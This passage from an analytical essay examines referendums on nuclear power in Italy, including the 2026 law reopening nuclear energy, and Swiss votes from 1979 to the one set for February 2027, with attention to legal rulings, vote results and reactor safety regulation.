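The court did not define either condition. Ferri reasons that a change of government is not enough, because Monti had replaced Berlusconi in November 2011 and the court still found that nothing relevant had changed. He concludes that the political framework changes when voters elect a new parliament. New facts, such as a scientific discovery or a sudden economic shock, could justify an earlier reversal. But judging whether such facts matter means guessing whether voters would now decide differently, and nobody knows why they decided as they did. Some may have voted yes for opposite reasons. Ferri thinks the court was mainly warning parliament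 to be careful until the next election.

Other lawyers objected that the constitution ranks a popular vote no higher than an act of parliament. If so, a new majority could reverse a referendum at once, and referendums would achieve very little against a determined government, as the 23 days showed. The court's compromise seems sensible, though it protects a result for only a few years.

### The law of 2026

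Italy has elected a new parliament three times since 2011. On Ferri's reading, the bar on restoring the nuclear rules ended with the first of these elections, in February 2013.

Giorgia Meloni's government sent its nuclear bill to parliament in October 2025. The Chamber of Deputies passed it in June 2026 by 155 votes to 86, with eight abstentions, and the Senate gave final approval on 23 September by 81 to 51, with seven abstentions. ABC News' *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (2026) reports that the law authorises no reactor. The law gives the government twelve months to write decrees on licensing, safety standards, waste and site criteria. According to World Nuclear News, the government must also draw up a national nuclear programme, set up an independent nuclear safety authority and run information campaigns.

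Camera dei deputati's *Delega al Governo in materia di energia nucleare sostenibile* (2025) contains the bill as first presented and the government's case for it. Under the plan, the environment ministry would issue permits and a new authority would handle safety. Companies would have to guarantee the costs of construction, operation and dismantling. In the government's scenarios, 8 to 16 gigawatts of nuclear capacity would meet 11 to 22 percent of electricity demand by 2050. Euronews' *L'Italia torna al nucleare, approvata la legge delega* (2026) reports that the government expects the first plants in 2033 or 2034. That would be fast for a country with no sites, no licensing rules and no authority ready to review a new design. An existing inspectorate oversees the old plants and their waste.

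Much of this resembles what voters rejected. The 2009 act also delegated the details to the government, created a safety agency and ordered a publicity campaign. The decrees will make the resemblance closer, since any workable scheme needs a way to choose sites and probably some payment to host communities. Italians repealed rules on both in 1987, and the 2011 petition targeted later rules on the same subjects. Regions and municipalities have already raised both issues. In July 2025 most regions supported the bill on condition that the government obtain their agreement to the decrees, while Sardinia, Tuscany and Umbria opposed it. The national association of municipalities asked for an assessment of possible compensation for the areas chosen.

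If the government had issued such decrees in August 2011, the court would very probably have annulled them. The defence of the new law therefore has to rest mainly on what has changed since.

### Whether the reactors are new

The government mainly argues that nuclear technology has changed. Its report on the bill says today's nuclear power is not "technologically comparable" with the kind Italy gave up after its referendums, and quotes judgment 199 to argue that the old votes are no obstacle. The government promises to dismantle Italy's former first- and second-generation plants and hopes to use advanced third-generation reactors instead, followed later by a fourth generation. These include small modular reactors, usually of up to 300 megawatts, which companies would build in series in factories and assemble on site.

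The comparison works for 1987 but not for 2011. Nobody in 2011 proposed to build a second-generation plant. ENEL and EDF had in mind the EPR, a third-generation reactor with a double containment building and a chamber to catch a melted core. It belongs to the family of designs that the government now calls a leap forward. The petition also didn't mention a type of reactor. In January 2011 the court read its aim as preventing the construction of any new nuclear plant.

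Small reactors are more likely to make a real difference to the risk. They hold less fuel, so there is less heat to remove after a shutdown and less radioactivity to release, and some designs cool themselves for days without pumps. But they also produce less electricity, so replacing one 1,600-megawatt EPR would take five or six 300-megawatt reactors. The total risk falls only if the risk from each reactor, counting both the chance of an accident and the harm it would do, falls by a larger factor than the number of reactors rises. That depends on the design, and no Italian authority has assessed a small reactor design for construction.

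A parliamentary inquiry heard both hopes and doubts about nuclear power. Camera dei deputati's *Delega al Governo in materia di energia nucleare sostenibile* (2026), a research dossier on the bill, lists concerns about the cost per unit of power, the volume of waste, and the difficulty of finding sites in a country prone to earthquakes, floods and landslides.

The government's stronger argument is that circumstances other than reactor technology have changed since 2011. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 exposed Italy's dependence on imported gas. The European Union has set a target of climate neutrality by 2050, and in 2022 it added nuclear power, under conditions, to its list of sustainable investments. These are changes of fact in the ordinary sense, and Italy has held three general elections since the referendum. The law is therefore probably constitutional, even if the new reactors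 turn out to be much like those of 2011.

Opponents answer mostly on other grounds. Alfonso Pecoraro Scanio, a former environment minister, accuses the government of ignoring the popular will and the economic evidence. In a statement carried by Tuttoggi.info (*Pecoraro Scanio "A 15 anni dalla vittoria nuovo referendum contro nucleare"*, 2026), he calls fission too expensive and too slow to build, and points to the public money that France has had to put into EDF. Michele Governatori of ECCO, a climate think tank, welcomes a legal framework but expects it to show how few private investors are interested. ABC News reports industry estimates of 3 to 6 billion euros for a single 300-megawatt reactor. Italy still has no permanent store for the waste from its old plants, although the 2011 petition deliberately left the rules for building one in place.

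The complaint about the popular will is weak as a legal argument, but it has some political force. A parliament elected in 2022 has reversed a vote in which half the electorate supported repeal. In a June 2026 survey, about 55 percent of Italians favoured new-generation plants, so the reversal may well match current opinion. Giornale di Brescia argues that the old vote is not a permanent measure of opinion, but that politicians should not forget it. In the province of Brescia, which has many steelworks and foundries, 91 percent voted for repeal in 2011, but the surrounding region of Lombardy now includes nuclear power in its energy scenarios.

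### A third referendum

The minister responsible, Gilberto Pichetto Fratin, has given different answers about another vote. In early June 2026 he said he did not fear one, according to Sky TG24's *Pichetto Fratin* (2026). Ten days later he took a referendum in 2028 or 2029 for granted, according to a headline on the news aggregator Zazoom, *Nucleare Pichetto Fratin spinge per nuovo referendum* (2026). By mid-July he did not expect one and thought it would be "absurd", as quoted in QdS's *Nucleare, Pichetto* (2026), though he left the question for the future. Pecoraro Scanio has called for a referendum, but no petition appears to have been filed.

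Nobody may file a referendum petition during the last year of a parliament's term, or for six months after an election has been called. The present parliament's term ends in the autumn of 2027, so filing is already closed. Petitions filed by the end of September lead to a vote the following spring. If the election takes place on schedule, the earliest possible vote is in the spring of 2029, though an early election could bring it forward to 2028. By then the decrees should exist, and campaigners could challenge actual rules on sites and permits. Under the court's ruling of January 2011, the Euratom treaty should not prevent such a vote.

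The quorum would be a harder obstacle. If 55 percent of Italians favour new plants, at most 45 percent oppose them. Even if every opponent voted, they would fall short of half the electorate, and supporters could save the law by staying at home. In June 2025 five referendums on employment and citizenship failed with a turnout of about 30 percent. Campaigners would need either a large shift in opinion, such as the one Fukushima caused, or another question on the same ballot that draws voters who do not much care about reactors.

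## Switzerland 1979 to 2003: repeated votes on building and closing plants

Between February 1979 and May 2003, Swiss voters voted on seven national proposals on nuclear power. They accepted two restrictions on new plants and rejected five proposals that went further. From 1984 Switzerland had five reactors: two at Beznau and one each at Mühleberg, Gösgen and Leibstadt. Companies had permits for sites at Kaiseraugst, Graben and Verbois, but never built plants there.

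The longest fight was over a plant planned at Kaiseraugst, on the Rhine just upstream of Basel. The site was in the canton of Aargau, so the two Basel cantons had no power over it. The company Motor-Columbus received the site permit in 1969, and opponents occupied the site for almost two months in 1975, according to Ackermann, Berclaz and colleagues (2025) in *Sélection d'article sur la politique suisse*, a chronicle from the University of Bern.

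### Consent within 30 kilometres

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1959, licences depended only on technical requirements, so a plant found safe could be licensed without anyone deciding whether the country needed it or whether people accepted the residual risk. In 1976 a cross-party committee submitted a popular initiative with more than 120,000 signatures to change this.

The Bundesversammlung's *Bundesbeschluss über die Volksinitiative «zur Wahrung der Volksrechte und der Sicherheit»* (1978), the parliamentary decree that put the initiative to the vote, contains its text. Under the initiative, a new plant would still have had to protect people and the environment, but would also have needed local consent. Voters in the host municipality and its neighbours would have decided together, and those in each canton within 30 kilometres separately. They would have seen the emergency plans at least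 six months before the first vote. Parliament could then have granted a concession for up to 25 years, and any extension would have required a new procedure.

The initiative thus left safety to the authorities and let the people nearest the plant decide whether it was acceptable. It also created many vetoes. If four cantons lie within range of a site and each independently has a 70 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all four agree is only 24 percent.

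A later dispute over a waste store in the canton of Nidwalden shows how such a rule can work. In 1995 the host municipality, Wolfenschiessen, accepted a compensation contract by 322 votes to 189. The canton's voters narrowly rejected the store a year later, and 57.5 percent voted against exploratory drilling in 2002, according to *スイスの国民投票* (2004), an article in the Japanese nuclear encyclopaedia ATOMICA.

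The government argued against the initiative in the Bundesrat's *Volksabstimmung vom 18. Februar 1979* (1979), the booklet it sent to voters. It said that energy supply was a national task, that many regions depended on others to tolerate power stations, and that a single municipality or neighbouring canton should not be able to stop a plant. This was a serious objection, but it applies to any local veto and does not show that the people near Kaiseraugst were wrong about the risk.

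The government also objected that the initiative demanded a majority of everyone entitled to vote, which would count abstentions as no votes. Under that rule, even a 12 to 1 vote in favour, the ratio an environmental article achieved in 1971, would have required turnout above 54 percent. The booklet put "majority of those entitled to vote" in quotation marks, but the phrase does not appear in the initiative, which required the "consent" of those entitled to vote. The initiative's sponsors rejected the government's reading.

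The government told voters that the 1959 act already provided the safety the initiative sought. It also defended the act's 200-million-franc limit on a plant owner's liability against the initiative's demand for insurance that would cover all victims.

The campaign was one of the fiercest of the decade. Publicly owned electricity companies spent heavily against the initiative. The Social Democrats supported it, but Willi Ritschard, a party member and the energy minister, campaigned against it. On 18 February 1979, five weeks before the Three Mile Island accident, voters rejected the initiative by 965,927 to 920,480.

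About 15 percent of the no voters in a survey believed they had voted against building nuclear plants, so Menzi (2010), in *Spaltpilz Atomkraftwerke*, calls the result an accidental no. That share of all no voters would be about 145,000 people, more than three times the margin. But some yes voters may have made the opposite mistake, and the initiative also needed 12 of the 23 cantonal votes and won 9.

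### What the government conceded

The government had started work on its own reform in 1975, and parliament passed it in October 1978 as an alternative to the initiative. Every new plant would need a framework licence, which fixed the site and the main features of the project. The government could grant this licence only if Switzerland was likely to need the electricity, and parliament had to approve the decision. The owner would also have to show how the waste would go into safe, permanent storage and how the plant would close.

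The government thereby conceded that a safety finding was not enough. In its booklet for the next vote, it warned that without the reform, Switzerland would have to license plants even if it did not need their electricity (Bundesrat, 1979). Need is one way to judge acceptability, since a residual risk is harder to justify if the plant brings no benefit. Parliament would make this judgment. Anyone in Switzerland could object to an application, and later to the expert opinions on it, but neither the host region nor the country would vote on the plant.

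The rules were weaker for Kaiseraugst, Graben and Verbois, which already had site permits. The act limited the new examination of these projects to whether the electricity was needed. They did not have to meet the waste condition until the operating licence stage, so a company could finish a plant and then be unable to run it, as had just happened at Zwentendorf.

Radical opponents, including a group that favoured non-violent action at Kaiseraugst, gathered signatures against the reform because they wanted all construction stopped first. The electricity companies had also opposed it originally, but came to see it as reasonable compared with the initiative (Menzi 2010, *Die Rechnung geht auf*). The Social Democrats backed it as an improvement on the old law. On 20 May 1979, less than two months after the Three Mile Island accident, 68.9 percent of voters approved the reform, including some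 who wanted more reactors and some who wanted none. Only the canton of Jura rejected it.

### The end of Kaiseraugst

In December 1981 about 50 organisations submitted an initiative to ban new nuclear plants after Leibstadt. It also ruled out replacing the existing plants and left their closing dates to a later law. Bundesrat's *Volksabstimmung vom 23. September 1984* (1984) lists the sponsors' arguments, starting with their opposition to building Kaiseraugst. They considered it undemocratic to license the plant because both Basel cantons had clearly opposed it in their own votes.

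The government replied that without another plant of this size, Switzerland could run short of electricity in the 1990s. The sponsors pointed out that the country exported power, but it did so mainly in summer, and its hydroelectric plants produced much less in winter.

The government stated that more than 300 nuclear plants were operating worldwide and that their nuclear parts had never killed or seriously injured anyone. This was weak evidence about rare disasters. If those plants had run for an average of ten years each, they had completed about 3,000 reactor-years. Even if a deadly accident happened on average once in 3,000 reactor-years, the chance of seeing none by then would have been about 37 percent. That accident rate is a thousand times what Rasmussen's team had estimated for accidents with ten or more early deaths. The record also included the core melt at Three Mile Island, and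 the Chernobyl accident happened 19 months after the vote.

On 23 September 1984, 55 percent of voters rejected the initiative. The yes share was almost four points lower than in February 1979, but the question had changed. The earlier initiative did not permanently rule out nuclear power (Gerber 1984). The highest yes shares in the country were 74.4 percent in Basel-Stadt, the city canton, and 65.8 percent in neighbouring Basel-Landschaft (Menzi 2010, *Kernkraftwerke bleiben am Netz*).

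Parliament approved the framework licence for Kaiseraugst in 1985. By then the project also had a site permit and an official finding that the country needed it, and its opponents had lost two national votes. After Chernobyl, however, even its political supporters came to doubt that anyone could build it against the resistance around Basel. In March 1988 a group of them, including the right-wing politician Christoph Blocher, proposed abandoning it. A settlement became final in 1989, and the federal government paid the owners 350 million francs.

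The 1979 reform had already entitled the holder of a site permit to similar compensation if the authorities refused a framework licence for reasons beyond the company's control. Kaiseraugst had received its licence, so its payment rested on a political settlement, but in both cases the public would bear part of the cost of changing its mind. In effect, people around Basel obtained the veto that the country had narrowly refused them in 1979, but only nine years later, after the Chernobyl disaster.

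### Two answers on one day

After Chernobyl, opponents launched two initiatives. The Social Democrats wanted to ban new plants and close the existing ones "as quickly as possible". Groups from north-western Switzerland asked only for a ten-year moratorium on all licences for new plants. They had aimed it at the Kaiseraugst project but kept it going after that project ended because plants at Graben and Verbois were still possible.

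The government opposed both initiatives. It argued that a quick exit would badly damage the economy and that nuclear power harmed health and the environment less than fossil fuels. Sponsors of the exit initiative thought Switzerland could replace all its nuclear electricity by 2030, which the government called a dangerous illusion. *Trotz der Katastrophe von Tschernobyl* (Menzi 2010) cites a survey after the vote which found that more than a third of voters had expected the plants to close immediately. Voters had to guess when the plants would close because the exit initiative set no date.

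On 23 September 1990, 52.9 percent of voters rejected the exit and 54.5 percent accepted the moratorium, which also won 19.5 of the 23 cantonal votes. *Denkpause statt Sofortausstieg* (Menzi 2010) reports that the moratorium's supporters wanted time to develop other sources of energy. Accepting it meant giving up little, because the Kaiseraugst project had already been abandoned and the five operating reactors could continue. On the same day, 71 percent approved a constitutional article that gave the federal government more power over energy policy.

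Together, the two results meant keeping the existing plants and building no more for ten years, though possibly few voters wanted exactly that. The exit won 47.1 percent of the vote, and 45.5 percent opposed the moratorium. If everyone who supported the exit also supported the moratorium, only about 7 percent of voters accepted the moratorium and rejected the exit. This share may have been larger, since some people may have supported only the exit, but it cannot have been much smaller. Such a small group could decide both votes because the supporters of both measures and the opponents of both were nearly equal in number.

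### A vote on old reactors

The moratorium expired in 2000. By then opponents had submitted two more initiatives, again one for an exit from nuclear power and one for a halt to new plants. "Electricity without Nuclear" would have closed Beznau and Mühleberg within two years and the last reactor, Leibstadt, by 2014. "MoratoriumPlus" would have stopped new plants for another ten years and put a political check on old ones.

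*Bundesbeschluss über die Volksinitiative «MoratoriumPlus»* (Bundesversammlung, 2002) sets out the proposed procedure for a reactor approaching 40 years of operation. The owner would have had to report on the reactor's ageing, the resulting safety problems, and the measures and spending needed to bring it up to the latest international safety standards. Parliament could then have extended the reactor's life by decree, for at most ten years at a time, with each decree open to an optional referendum. Without a decree, the reactor would have had to close.

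The safety argument against this proposal was that a reactor should run for as long as it is safe. Metal weakens and equipment wears out with age, but how much depends on a reactor's materials, use and maintenance. A safety regulator can examine these changes, and may find good reason to close one reactor after 30 years and let another run beyond 40. The government made the same argument against a later initiative in 2013, saying that technical safety, not politics, should determine closing dates.

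This is a good argument against closing every reactor at 40, but a weaker one against holding a vote. Voters could not have kept an unsafe reactor running, because the regulator could still have shut it down. They would have decided whether to accept the residual risk of an old design for another ten years. A better objection is that an owner who might lose a vote in year 40 has less reason to pay for major safety improvements in year 35. The required report would have encouraged owners to promise that they would make improvements after the vote, but not necessarily to make them before it.

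In summarising the case against MoratoriumPlus, the government's *Botschaft zu den Volksinitiativen «MoratoriumPlus» und «Strom ohne Atom»* (Bundesrat, 2001) argued that the initiative would make it harder to meet climate targets and to keep the nuclear option open. The government expected no major economic effects, even if voters refused to let a reactor run beyond 40 years. The federal energy office (BFE) modelled the electricity supply assuming that every reactor would close at 40 years, although the initiative allowed extensions.

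In 1979 the government had refused to let the public vote on licences, but it now considered a new plant important enough for a national vote. The Nuclear Energy Act, which parliament passed in March 2003 as a counter-proposal, made any framework licence for a new plant subject to an optional referendum. The authorities would still decide how long existing plants could run.

On 18 May 2003, 66.3 percent of voters rejected the nuclear exit and 58.4 percent rejected MoratoriumPlus. Basel-Stadt was the only canton to accept the exit, and only the two Basel cantons accepted MoratoriumPlus, Basel-Landschaft with 50.2 percent. Business groups had budgeted 12 to 15 million francs for advertising. The ballot contained nine questions, the most since 1866, and voters followed the government's advice on all of them. The political analyst Hans Hirter said in Swissinfo's *Nuclear ban thrown out at the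 ballot box* that people who know little about a question tend to follow official advice.

Energy minister Moritz Leuenberger did not take the result as support for nuclear power and expected no new plants soon, according to Swissinfo's *Voters throw out nuclear ban*. *Kein zweiter Erfolg für AKW-Gegner* (Menzi 2010) gives grounds for his caution, reporting a survey in which most no voters also opposed new plants. Menzi attributes this contradiction to poor knowledge of the proposal. But a voter could consistently oppose new plants and reject MoratoriumPlus, either because of its rule on old reactors or because the new act already allowed a vote on each new plant.

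### Whether the answers fit together

The table shows what each proposal would have meant for existing and new plants.

| Vote | Existing plants | New plants | Yes (%) | Cantonal votes in favour (of 23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 1979 | Need a new concession from parliament | Need consent of nearby voters | 48.8 | 9 |
| May 1979 | May continue | Need proof of demand and parliament's approval | 68.9 | Not required |
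| 1984 | No replacement; a law sets closing dates | Banned after Leibstadt | 45.0 | 6 |
| 1990, exit | Close as quickly as possible | Banned | 47.1 | 7 |
| 1990, moratorium | May continue | No licences for ten years | 54.5 | 19.5 |
| 2003, exit | Close by 2014 | End of nuclear power | 33.7 | 0.5 |
| 2003, MoratoriumPlus | Possible referendum after 40 years | No licences for ten years | 41.6 | 1 |

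In the seven votes, the Swiss accepted restrictions on new plants when existing plants could carry on as before, and rejected every proposal that threatened existing plants. This pattern suggests that voters had not changed their minds when they rejected MoratoriumPlus in 2003 after accepting the moratorium in 1990, because the second proposal added a limit on old reactors.

Seven results are not many, however, and it is easy to find a rule in them afterward. Voters also followed the government's advice in six of the seven votes. The exception was the 1990 moratorium, which came four years after Chernobyl and required little of voters. Support for an exit fell from 47.1 percent in 1990 to 33.7 percent in 2003, so opinion probably did shift as time passed after the accident. Two later votes also fit the rule about existing plants, as voters rejected fixed closing dates in 2016 and accepted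 a ban on new plants in 2017.

The voters also changed. Turnout never exceeded about half the electorate, and anyone under 44 in May 2003 had been too young to vote in February 1979. The two Basel cantons voted most consistently, supporting the initiatives of 1979 and 1984, both initiatives of 1990 and MoratoriumPlus. Aargau, with three of the five reactors, was the canton most favourable to nuclear power in 2003. A national vote and a local one on Kaiseraugst would therefore have produced different results.

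## Switzerland 2016 to 2027: fixed closing dates or the regulator's judgment

Swiss reactors have open-ended operating licences, so an owner may run a reactor for as long as the safety regulator, the Federal Nuclear Safety Inspectorate (ENSI), finds it safe. In November 2016 voters rejected a 45-year limit on operation. Six months later they accepted a ban on new plants, and on 28 February 2027 they will decide whether to lift the ban.

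ENSI became independent of the federal energy office in 2009. It inspects the plants and examines a full safety review of each one every ten years. Owners must upgrade old reactors as far as experience and current technology require, and further if that reduces the danger at a reasonable cost. In some cases an owner must shut down a reactor at once, for example when calculations show that an accident would expose people nearby to more radiation than the law allows.

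### A vote after the safety review

Under the Nuclear Energy Act of 2003, a new plant needs three licences. The first is the general licence, which replaced the framework licence of 1979 and likewise fixes the plant's site and main features. ENSI reviews the application, and the government decides on it. If parliament approves the licence, it is open to an optional referendum. The construction and operating licences come later, and neither goes to a vote.

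This order is better than Austria's in 1978 because voters would have a safety finding before they decided, and the owner would not yet have built anything. However, an applicant need not choose a reactor at this stage, so ENSI could judge whether the site was suitable and whether a plant there could meet the safety requirements, but not how well the eventual reactor would meet them.

In 2008, power companies applied to build three new nuclear plants. Atel, later called Alpiq, wanted one near Gösgen, while Axpo and BKW wanted to replace the reactors at Beznau and Mühleberg. ENSI examined the hazards at each site, including earthquakes, floods and aircraft crashes, and in November 2010 found all three suitable. On 13 February 2011, about two years before a national vote was expected, voters in the canton of Bern backed a new plant at Mühleberg in an advisory vote, with 51.2 percent in favour.

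Four weeks later the tsunami struck Fukushima. On 14 March the energy minister, Doris Leuthard, suspended the applications so that ENSI could re-examine the safety standards, and in May the government decided to phase out nuclear power. The accident had cast doubt on how well any regulator could foresee the worst flood or earthquake, although nothing about the three Swiss sites had changed since November. The companies withdrew their applications in October 2016.

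No Swiss plant has therefore reached the vote that the 2003 act provided for. The first such vote may instead be on a waste store. In 2024 Nagra, the plant owners' waste organisation, applied for a general licence for a deep store at Nördlich Lägern, north of Zurich, and opponents could force a national vote on the licence.

### Forty-five years

The Greens launched their initiative after Fukushima. It would have banned new plants and closed the existing ones after at most 45 years. ENSI, the regulator, could still have closed a reactor earlier on its own judgment, but could not have let it run longer.

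The government's page on the vote, admin.ch's *Popular Initiative “For an orderly withdrawal from the nuclear energy programme”*, gives the closing years. Beznau 1 had already been operating for more than 45 years, and the initiative allowed it one more year.

| Reactor | Commercial operation began | Closing year under the initiative | What happened instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beznau 1 | 1969 | 2017 | Axpo plans to close it in 2033 |
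| Beznau 2 | 1972 | 2017 | Axpo plans to close it in 2032 |
| Mühleberg | 1972 | 2017 | BKW closed it in December 2019 |
| Gösgen | 1979 | 2024 | No closing date |
| Leibstadt | 1984 | 2029 | No closing date |

If Gösgen and Leibstadt each run for 60 years, the five reactors will complete about 63 more reactor-years than the initiative would have allowed. At Rasmussen's median estimate, the chance of at least one core melt during those extra reactor-years is about 0.3 percent, and at the upper end of his later range it is about 3 percent. These figures give only a rough idea of the risk at issue in the vote, because he studied American reactors of the 1970s and Swiss owners have since improved theirs.

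Supporters argued that nobody could still guarantee the safety of reactors that had been running since the early 1970s. The government objected mainly to the speed of the closures. It said renewable sources could not replace the lost electricity in time, so Switzerland would have to import more, often from coal-fired power stations. It added that the owners could claim compensation for investments they had made on the understanding that their licences were open-ended.

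Opponents also warned of blackouts. Beznau 1 and Leibstadt were both off the grid on the day of the vote, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss nuclear plants to remain on grid*. Together they made up nearly half of the country's nuclear capacity. There were no blackouts, which weakens the warning, but the country had to rely more on imports, as the government said it would after a quick exit.

On 27 November 2016, 54.2 percent of voters rejected the initiative. It won only six of the 26 cantons: Geneva, Vaud, Neuchâtel, Jura and the two Basels. Leuthard called the result a vote of confidence in the government's energy strategy, which also ended nuclear power but set no closing dates. Regula Rytz, the president of the Greens, thought the high yes vote of 45.8 percent showed that citizens wanted to leave nuclear power in the long run. Both readings can be true, because both sides had campaigned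 for an exit and disagreed about its timing.

### What ENSI found at Beznau

Beznau 1, one of the oldest power reactors in the world, had been out of service since March 2015. That year Axpo used ultrasound to examine the steel of the reactor's pressure vessel, which has no backup if it bursts. European regulators had recommended the check after inspectors found flaws in two Belgian reactors in 2012. Axpo found hundreds of small irregularities in the Beznau vessel.

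Axpo commissioned a replica of the affected steel ring, made by the original method, so that engineers could cut it up and study it. They concluded that the irregularities were inclusions of aluminium oxide left over from manufacture and did not endanger the vessel. ENSI consulted an international panel of experts and accepted this conclusion in March 2018. The reactor restarted that month, after three years offline.

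Both sides could use this case. ENSI had kept a reactor shut for three years while its owner lost money, which showed that it had real power to stop an unsafe plant. But the inclusions had been in the steel since the 1960s and went undetected for more than 45 years. An age limit would not have found them either, but it would have ended the risk from this and any other undiscovered flaw in 2017. It would also have closed a reactor that ENSI later judged safe.

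A fixed date can also discourage improvements. Once BKW had decided to close Mühleberg in 2019, it dropped an expensive set of safety improvements, and ENSI accepted smaller ones for the remaining years. ENSI favoured a compromise between the two positions that would have required owners, after 40 years of operation, to present a plan for further raising a reactor's safety during each additional decade. The National Council, the larger house of parliament, adopted a version of this rule in 2014, but parliament dropped it in 2016.

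### The earthquake limit

The other dispute over Beznau was about what counted as safe. After Fukushima, ENSI asked Axpo to show that the plant could withstand an earthquake of a size expected on average once in 10,000 years. Axpo had to prove that cooling would continue even if one further component failed, and that nobody nearby would receive a radiation dose above 100 millisieverts. By the usual estimate, a dose of that size raises a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer by about half a percentage point. ENSI accepted Axpo's proof in July 2012.

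Some residents near the plant thought ENSI had applied the wrong limit. The radiation ordinance set a limit of 1 mSv for accidents expected between once in 100 and once in 10,000 years, and 100 mSv for those expected between once in 10,000 and once in a million years. Read literally, the ordinance put an earthquake expected once in 10,000 years in both groups.

Engineers agreed that the calculated dose was 78 mSv, but lawyers had to decide which limit applied. The residents argued that Beznau passed if the limit was 100 mSv, but that the owner had to stop the plant immediately if it was 1 mSv (energisch.ch, 2015).

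The Federal Supreme Court upheld the limit of 100 mSv in its *Urteil vom 25. März 2021* (2021), more than eight years after ENSI had accepted the proof. Regulators had always placed the 10,000-year earthquake among the rarest accidents that a plant must withstand. Nobody could say how strong a still rarer earthquake would be, so if the higher limit did not apply to this one, it would never apply to earthquakes. The judges also pointed out that 1 mSv is the limit for a whole year of normal operation, and thought it excessively strict to demand the same after such a rare earthquake, because the rules aim at appropriate protection, not the greatest possible.

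The residents won on another point. ENSI had asked for proof only for the 10,000-year earthquake, and the court held that it should also have asked for proof for a more frequent one. A more frequent earthquake is weaker and causes a lower dose, but the legal dose limit for it is a hundred times lower. If an earthquake expected once in 9,000 years caused a dose of 70 mSv, it would be less harmful than the one ENSI had examined, yet the dose would be seventy times the limit. The court concluded that ENSI had supervised inadequately and broken federal law. It required ENSI to demand the missing proof unless later reviews had made it unnecessary.

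The court did not order Beznau to close, because no safety review had shown a dose above 1 mSv in a more frequent earthquake. This was partly because ENSI had never asked for such a review. The court added that if Axpo had tried to supply the proof and failed, the wording of the rules would have required an immediate shutdown.

So when the government told voters in 2016 that reactors could run for as long as they were safe, ENSI lacked one of the proofs it should have had for Beznau. Voters who relied on the regulator had weaker assurance than they knew, although this does not show that the plant was unsafe.

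The plant operators' association, swissnuclear (2023), argued that the residents' demands could only lead to the closure of every Swiss plant, and that the residents were seeking by the legal back door what voters had repeatedly rejected. This objection is weak because voters had rejected closing dates, not the radiation limits, and had done so after the government promised that only safe plants would run. Residents who ask a court to enforce the limits are asking the government to keep that promise.

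The case also shows that a safety finding depends partly on a judgment about what risk is acceptable. ENSI can calculate that a 10,000-year earthquake would expose people near the plant to 78 mSv, but somebody has to decide that they should accept up to 100 mSv. The chance of such an earthquake during the 64 years that Axpo plans to run Beznau 1 is about 0.6 percent. The government sets the limit by ordinance, without a vote in parliament or a referendum. In 2019, while the case was before the courts, it rewrote the rules so that the 100 mSv limit clearly applies to the 10,000-year earthquake and a 1 mSv limit to the 1,000-year one.

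### The ban of 2017

Parliament had passed a new Energy Act in September 2016, two months before the vote on the Greens' initiative. It subsidised renewable energy, set no closing dates and banned general licences for new nuclear plants. The right-wing Swiss People's Party collected signatures for a referendum, and the subsidies were one of its main complaints.

On 21 May 2017 voters accepted the act by 1,322,263 to 949,053, or 58.2 percent, according to IFES's *Swiss Confederation Referendum*. The yes share was 12 points higher than for the initiative six months earlier, although both measures banned new plants. The act set no closing dates, which probably explains much of the difference and fits the pattern of the earlier Swiss votes. But voters could only accept or reject the act as a whole. Someone who liked the solar subsidies and did not mind nuclear power had to accept the ban to get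 them, and someone who opposed both the subsidies and the ban had only one no vote to reject them.

The ban also put the voters' decision ahead of ENSI's, ruling out all new plants regardless of what ENSI might find when reviewing an application.

### How parliament came to lift the ban

In February 2024 supporters of nuclear power submitted an initiative called "Stop the Blackout", which would amend the constitution to permit all climate-friendly ways of producing electricity. In August 2025 the government responded with an indirect counter-proposal, an ordinary law that parliament offers in place of a constitutional amendment. This law would lift the ban on new nuclear plants.

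The Council of States, the smaller house of parliament, approved the bill in March 2026 by 26 votes to 12, according to economiesuisse's *Facts beat polemics* (2026). On 15 June the National Council voted 100 to 97 to send the bill back to the government, as the roll call in the Swiss Parliament's *«Jederzeit Strom für alle (Blackout stoppen)» Volksinitiative und indirekter Gegenentwurf* (2026) shows. The majority first wanted to know who would pay for new plants. The next day, the Council of States refused to send the bill back.

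On 18 June the National Council reversed itself by 100 to 98, according to the Swiss Parliament, and then approved the bill. The three extra votes came from two members who had abstained and one more member of the Centre Party, while another Centre member was absent. The People's Party and the Radical-Liberals voted solidly to go ahead. The Social Democrats, Greens and Green Liberals voted solidly against, along with most of the Centre Party.

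Opponents needed 50,000 signatures to force a vote and handed in 131,793 on 6 October, according to *Abstimmung am 28. Februar 2027* (2026), a statement by their alliance, Nein zu neuen AKW. Three weeks later the government set the vote for 28 February 2027. Italy's parliament had also reopened the way to nuclear power that autumn, but the Swiss will vote on their own change before it takes effect.

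A yes vote lifts the ban and needs only a simple majority of voters. Swissinfo's *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power in February 2027* reports that the ballot has four other questions, including one on foie gras imports.

Neither result would settle the matter for good. If voters approve the law, opponents could still force a national vote on the general licence for any new plant. If voters reject it, the "Stop the Blackout" initiative could return, because its sponsors withdrew it in June 2026 only on condition that the law is not rejected, according to SRF's *«Blackout stoppen»: Initiative bedingt zurückgezogen*. As a constitutional amendment, the initiative would need a majority of both voters and cantons.

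### Safety, cost and supply

The alliance against new plants argues that for years to come Switzerland could build only conventional reactors, which can suffer a core melt. It says Fukushima showed that a core melt can happen even in a country with very high safety standards, and it argues that a densely populated country should not take that risk.

The alliance for lifting the ban replies that safety, like site selection and financing, should be addressed in the later licensing procedure. It stresses that the vote does not authorise any plant or change the public's rights to take part, according to World Nuclear News' *Swiss citizens may get to vote on construction of new reactors* (2026).

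Swiss rules require new reactors to have a calculated core-damage frequency of no more than 1 in 100,000 per year. If the calculation is right, a reactor running for 60 years has at most a 0.06 percent chance of a core melt. The Gösgen reactor, which started up in 1979, gives opponents a reason to doubt such calculations. In 2025 new analyses showed that a broken feedwater pipe could strain the system more than its designers had assumed, and the reactor stayed shut for months. The case is weaker evidence about modern designs than about old plants, but the same regulator would have to review both.

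Opponents also say there is still no solution for the waste. That is less true now than in 2017, because Nagra has since applied for permission to build a store, though approval and construction will take many years.

BKW's head of production said in October that new plants were "not realistic" in Switzerland under present conditions, and that the price would be towards the upper end of estimates of 10 to 40 billion francs. The alliance against new plants quotes these remarks, although BKW belongs to the alliance for lifting the ban. BKW can consistently support lifting the ban without planning to build, but its doubts support the opponents' claim that no private investor would carry the cost alone and that taxpayers or electricity customers would have to share it.

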